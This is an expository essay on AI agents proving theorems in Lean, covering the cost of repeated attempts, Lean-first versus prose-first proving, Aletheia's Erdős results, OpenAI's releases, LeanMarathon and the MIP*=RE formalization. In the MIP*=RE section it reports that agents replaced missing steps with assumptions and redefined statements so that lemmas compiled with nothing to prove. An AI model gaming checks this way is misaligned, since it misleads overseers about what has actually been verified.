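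An attempt that has stopped making progress is a different matter. If the model has committed itself to a bad approach, a longer run may only produce more of the same, and a new copy may try something better. Repeating can even save money when some attempts succeed quickly and others drag on. Moalla and colleagues give a made-up example in which an attempt has three possible outcomes:

- an 80% chance of success after $1;
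- a 10% chance of success after $100;
- a 10% chance of failure after $100.

One attempt succeeds 90% of the time and costs $20.80 on average. Two parallel attempts that stop at the first proof succeed 99% of the time and cost only $9.92, because they are unlikely to both be slow. Among the real problems, #152 comes closest to this pattern. About five in 16 of h1's attempts solved it, and groups of six attempts succeeded 94% of the time at an average cost of $535.

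More machinery makes sense when repeated attempts keep failing and there is a specific reason to think it would help. On #125, D, which combines AlphaProof with a shared pool, succeeded in half its runs, while single copies of A succeeded about once in 100. An agent called MerLean proved BurnsidePrimeDegree, a theorem in group theory, in just over three hours by breaking it into 32 parts. With the same model, Claude Opus 4.7, h1 failed 11 times at a total cost of $6,000.

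It may still be better to try a newer model before building an elaborate system, because the system takes time to build and the new model may make it unnecessary. h1 later proved the same theorem with GPT-5.6 Sol, without any change to its basic loop. Tsoukalas and colleagues expect D's advantage on the hardest problems to shrink as models improve.

Speed is another reason to use several agents. Numina proved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition in 65 hours of computing time, with a budget of $1,800. It can call on several models and uses a team of agents for its hardest problem. h1, using GPT-5.2, proved all 12 for $565 but took 161 hours.

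Very large projects may also need agents that can share results. h1 works on a single file, so it can't manage a proof that spans many files. According to Moalla and colleagues, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, using about 10,000 agents that exchanged millions of messages over 88 hours.

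## Proving in Lean from the start or formalizing a finished argument

Agents A, D and h1 all write their proofs in Lean from the start. The alternative is to find a proof in ordinary mathematical language and translate it into Lean afterwards. The two routes make different demands:

| | Lean from the start | Ordinary language first |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Has to find the idea and write valid Lean together | Can concentrate on the idea, but has to judge its own reasoning |
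| Library | Needs the background theorems during the search | Needs them only for the translation, when it is clear which ones the proof uses |
| Human reader | Checks the statement, then reads proofs that have passed | Has to look for errors in the prose, or wait for the translation |

The two routes overlap in practice. In the recorded run on #125, the model settled on an answer in English before it wrote any Lean, but it then had to turn each idea into code that compiled. When a model finishes its argument before formalizing it, it can write twenty pages before anything checks them.

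### What Lean would have saved Aletheia's graders

Tsoukalas and colleagues argue for starting in Lean because experts have to validate an informal AI proof carefully, even if it is only going to be translated into Lean later. With a Lean check, experts don't have to review false proofs. The check also catches errors in intermediate steps, which would otherwise invalidate the steps that depend on them and limit how much work people can hand to an AI.

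Another Google DeepMind project provides a test of this argument. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes running the agent Aletheia in December 2025 on all 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. Aletheia writes its proofs in ordinary language, and a language model inside the system checks them.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
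| Problems tried | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's own checker passed | 212 |
| Answers that people could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new answers | 5 |

Aletheia's checker had passed all 200 of the graded answers, but mathematicians read them and found that 137 were fundamentally flawed. Most of the initial graders were not experts in the relevant fields, and they worked quickly to cut the pool to 27 candidates for the specialists. Lean would have rejected the flawed proofs without taking up anyone's time, which strongly supports the argument for proving in Lean from the start.

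Lean would have helped less with the 50 answers that were technically correct but missed the point of the question. In most of these, Aletheia picked the wrong meaning of a technical term because nobody had given it the definitions on Bloom's website. A Lean statement fixes the definitions beforehand, but its author can also pick the wrong meaning, as happened with "density" in #125 and #741(i). In #75, the mistake came from one of Erdős's papers. The website had copied it accurately, and a faithful Lean translation would have included it too.

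The longest and hardest part of the project was checking whether each correct solution addressed the intended problem and whether somebody had already published it. This checking reduced the number of apparently new solutions from nine to five. Feng and colleagues point out that formal verification can't help with either question. Starting in Lean would therefore have removed the most common kind of failure, but the checking would still have been necessary.

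### Why 6.5% and 2.5% are not comparable

Feng and colleagues report that 13 of 200 candidates from Aletheia (6.5%) were "meaningfully correct". The 200 exclude 488 problems for which Aletheia's checker passed no answer and 12 answers that were too ambiguous to grade. The percentage therefore depends on how strict the checker is. If it had rejected 100 more of the flawed answers, the same 13 solutions would have made up 13% of the candidates.

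AlphaProof Nexus solved nine of the 353 entries it tried, or 2.5%. The corresponding figure for Aletheia is 13 of 700, or 1.9%, but eight of those 13 solutions were already in the literature. Aletheia found five of the eight there and worked out the other three itself before people found earlier versions. The remaining five answers, 0.7% of the 700, appear to be new, though three of them each settle only one part of a problem.

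The success rates of 0.7% and 2.5% do not show that starting in Lean works better. The 353 entries cover only questions that volunteers had managed to state in Lean, and the two systems used different models and budgets. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey co-authored by Terence Tao, recommends judging such results along with their target statements, tools, computing and human help, because a success rate alone can hide all of these.

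### What a Lean search cannot easily use

Aletheia could try all 700 problems because it needed only their wording. Feng and colleagues considered using Lean but objected that so little research mathematics exists in Lean that a model would lose many of its tools. For example, Aletheia's solution to problem #652 immediately reduces the problem to published results, which a prose proof can cite. A Lean agent would have to prove any of those results that Mathlib lacks.

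Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, built a system meant to combine the benefits of both routes. Its first agent, Rethlas, writes a proof in prose using a search engine that covers about 13.6 million theorems, definitions and other statements from research papers. By comparison, Mathlib has about 267,000 theorems. The second agent, Archon, translates the finished proof into Lean.

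The system solved a problem in commutative algebra that D. D. Anderson had posed in 2014. The search engine found a result by Jensen that was crucial to the proof. Archon then formalized the finished prose proof, filling nontrivial gaps in both the proof and the papers it cited. The final version passed Comparator.

The weakness of this route is that people or language models have to judge whether the prose is right before it is translated. For example, OpenAI released 722 papers in October. According to Liu, they came from about 4,000 attempted problems, and about half were unverified at release. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. The accompanying notes, quoted in Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), warn that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

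AI reviewers can help, but they miss some mistakes. Liu describes a number theory paper in which three leading models found no error in 12 rounds of review. OSVerify, a checking agent that Liu helped develop, then found one. It also found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. These examples were selected, so we can't estimate an error rate from them. But they show why a prose proof that has passed an AI review is much less certain than a Lean proof.

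### OpenAI's ten results of August 2026

The clearest success for the ordinary-language route is a set of ten results that OpenAI released on 1 August. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an internal version of Astra, then the company's next major model, found the arguments. People used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean.

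OpenAI's model settled Erdős problem #183, which concerns triangles in coloured networks. If every pair of N points is joined by a line in one of k colours, and N is large enough, three of the points must form a triangle of a single colour. With two colours, six points are enough. The model proved that the number of points needed grows faster than exponentially as k increases. Other results include a solution to Erdős problem #146 and a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says that certain groups are determined by an algebra built from them.

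Bloom lists #146 and #183 among the few AI successes on famous Erdős problems, so these results are more impressive than AlphaProof Nexus's nine. They show that a model can find important proofs without compiler feedback and translate them into Lean afterwards. The comparison does not prove that working in ordinary language first is better, because OpenAI's model was also newer.

OpenAI estimates that the tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at an earlier model's prices. The wording suggests a total for all ten, although the programmer Willison (2026) took it as a limit for each. OpenAI gives no separate cost for the manuscripts or the Lean code. Willison also notes that OpenAI did not say how many problems the model had failed to solve.

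Liu reports that researchers in the field said key ideas might have come from their unpublished work. A Lean check cannot show where an idea came from.

### The Hirsch conjecture

A polytope is a shape with flat sides in any number of dimensions. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture was about how many edges one must follow to get from one corner to another. In 1957 Warren Hirsch asked whether this distance is always at most the number of faces minus the number of dimensions. A three-dimensional cube has six faces, so its limit is three, which is exactly the distance between opposite corners. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded the limit by only 5%. Mathematicians then asked whether some polynomial in the number of faces and the number of dimensions gives a limit that always holds.

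On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that no polynomial in the number of sides bounds the number of steps needed to get from one corner of a polytope to another along its edges. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the result is stronger than the original question required. It holds even if a single step can go between any two corners of the same face, including a face with many dimensions, provided that the number of dimensions grows more slowly than any fixed power of the number of sides.

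Huiberts, who works on these problems, had not read the proof but believed the result because it came with a Lean certificate. The certificate served as the filter that Tsoukalas and colleagues describe, in this case for a 57-page paper. It is unclear whether the model worked in Lean from the start or formalized a finished argument. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI has not disclosed what it asked the model to do, how much computing it used or how far people steered it.

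### The exotic four-dimensional spheres

In December, OpenAI released six papers and a Lean proof about exotic four-dimensional spheres, which are equivalent to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. One such sphere is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture.

The Lean proof uses a different argument from the main paper. The paper tells the spaces apart with Khovanov homology, a tool from knot theory. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the Lean proof counts "nonabelian monopoles", solutions to certain equations related to physics, to show that one of the constructed spaces is exotic. The formal theorem is that the conjecture is false, and the Lean proof does not cover the papers' other results, such as the existence of infinitely many exotic spheres.

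The release also shows why it matters who ran the check. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*, reports that OpenAI did not run Lean or Comparator when it added the files to its public collection. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) found that the collection listed the proof's review status as "unchecked". A separate public build has since accepted the proof, with only the standard axioms and no gaps, so the conjecture is false if the Lean statement expresses it correctly. Reading that statement is important because an earlier Lean version of the conjecture left out a condition, and h1 easily disproved it.

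The Khovanov argument has no Lean proof yet. It uses "lasagna modules", which Kim Morrison developed with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) jokes that without a Lean proof "maybe it is nonsense", and has started a public project to formalize the argument, where anyone can use an AI to work on the unfinished parts. This project again formalizes an argument first written in ordinary language, but here the most famous consequence already has a proof.

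### Translating whole papers

A research paper is much harder to translate than a single lemma. It may need hundreds of statements that all fit together, and changing one definition can break proofs far away. LeanMarathon, a system described by Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LeanMarathon*, manages this with a "blueprint", a Lean file that contains both the code and the prose. A simplified entry looks like this:

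```lean
@[blueprint "lem:tail-bound"
  (statement := /-- the lemma in ordinary language -/)
  (proof := /-- the proof in prose, citing other lemmas -/)]
lemma tail_bound : ... := by
  sorry_using [first_lemma, second_lemma]
```

The last line marks the proof as missing and names the lemmas it should use. A program checks that the citations in the prose match the dependencies in the code, so one can't change without the other.

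Four kinds of agent work on the file:

- The **Blueprinter** reads the paper and breaks its argument into lemmas.
- The **Target-Reviewer** compares the main theorems with statements that people have supplied. It can't edit the file.
- Each **Worker** proves one lemma, starting with those that depend on no unproved lemmas.
- The **Refiner** repairs problems that affect several lemmas.

The reviewer has to approve the main statements before the Workers begin. Otherwise they could spend hours proving lemmas for the wrong theorem.

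In three runs, LeanMarathon translated two papers on four Erdős problems into Lean. It proved all seven main theorems and 258 lemmas and theorems in total. One of the problems was #1051, which Aletheia had earlier solved in prose. Aristotle, a commercial agent, failed on both papers after tens of hours. The comparison does not show how much the blueprint helped, because Aristotle has its own specially trained model.

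### A theorem behind MIP* = RE

A larger project tackled part of MIP* = RE, a theorem about what a referee can verify by questioning two powerful but untrusted provers who share quantum entanglement. The proof relies on a test of whether the provers' answers are consistent with a single low-degree polynomial. An error in the analysis of an earlier test had affected several published results, including the original proof of MIP* = RE, so the replacement test was a natural candidate for a machine check.

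In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) report that AI agents formalized the theorem about the new test in 63 days, writing all 126,367 lines of Lean. People set the goals, decided what to do when the code and the paper disagreed, and checked the final definitions. An author of the original paper helped check the main statements.

Progress was hard to measure by counting `sorry` placeholders. On 29 April only one remained, but 114 of the 283 statements the team was tracking were still unfinished. Agents had often replaced a missing step with an assumption, so the lemma compiled but anyone using it had to prove the assumption. In other cases they changed the statement. For instance, the paper proves that two expressions for a certain operator are equal, but an early Lean draft defined the operator as the second expression, which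 left nothing to prove. When the team restored the correct statements, the number of `sorry` placeholders rose to ten before falling to zero on 23 May.

The translation also uncovered errors in two conditions of the published theorem and in several intermediate error bounds. Neither the authors nor the referees had caught these errors, and finding them is a considerable advantage of formalizing existing papers. A later application of the system produced a sharper final bound.

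The project suggests that gaps in Mathlib are becoming less of an obstacle. The agents built several missing foundations, including parts of quantum measurement theory and optimization theory. They could do this because the paper showed what was needed, whereas an agent still looking for a proof might build the wrong theory. With newer models, the team then formalized a second part of MIP* = RE in about 300 hours, using 13.7 billion tokens. Thomas Vidick has since completed the full proof, building on the first library.

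Easier translation into Lean weakens the case for starting there, because a machine can then check a prose proof before an expert reads it. But if most prose proofs are wrong, as Aletheia's were, much of the translation work will be wasted. When a translation fails, it is also hard to tell whether the argument is wrong or the agent just couldn't formalize it. Starting in Lean therefore still makes sense for a long list of conjectures that need little background, such as the OEIS set, while ordinary language is better for a problem that depends on a large literature.

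### Making the proofs readable

A checked proof can give a reader little idea of why the theorem is true. Tsoukalas and colleagues published prose versions of only some of their agent's proofs. Six people wrote these versions from an agent's drafts. Starting in Lean therefore postpones explaining a proof until after the check, but nobody has to write up a proof that fails.

Prose from an AI usually needs rewriting too. Feng and colleagues rewrote all of Aletheia's solutions, which were much wordier than journal articles and contained minor errors. They believe people should always write mathematics papers, because only a person can take responsibility for the exposition and crediting earlier work.

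The largest Lean proofs are far too long for anyone to read. According to Liu, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean and a short explanatory note, with no conventional paper. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an AI could translate such a proof back into prose at several levels of detail, from an overview to a full derivation. LeanMarathon's blueprints partly do this by keeping an explanation beside each lemma.

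Mathematicians have also begun to simplify AI proofs themselves, usually with AI help. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports on one of OpenAI's October results, a proof that Landau-Siegel zeros do not exist. These hypothetical solutions of certain equations in number theory would have meant that prime numbers behave very strangely. Within weeks, mathematicians posted a series of simpler proofs.

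Ben Green produced an especially elegant version of the proof through conversations with Astra, and claims no human originality for it. Others used Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to simplify it further. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, got the proof down to three pages as a side effect of trying to use more elementary methods.

Bryce Kerr, who assembled another version, generally asks an AI to explain the main ideas of an AI paper rather than reading it directly. Kerr then tries to fill in the details alone and goes back to the AI with questions when stuck. The explanation may contain mistakes, but working out the details gives Kerr a chance to catch them.
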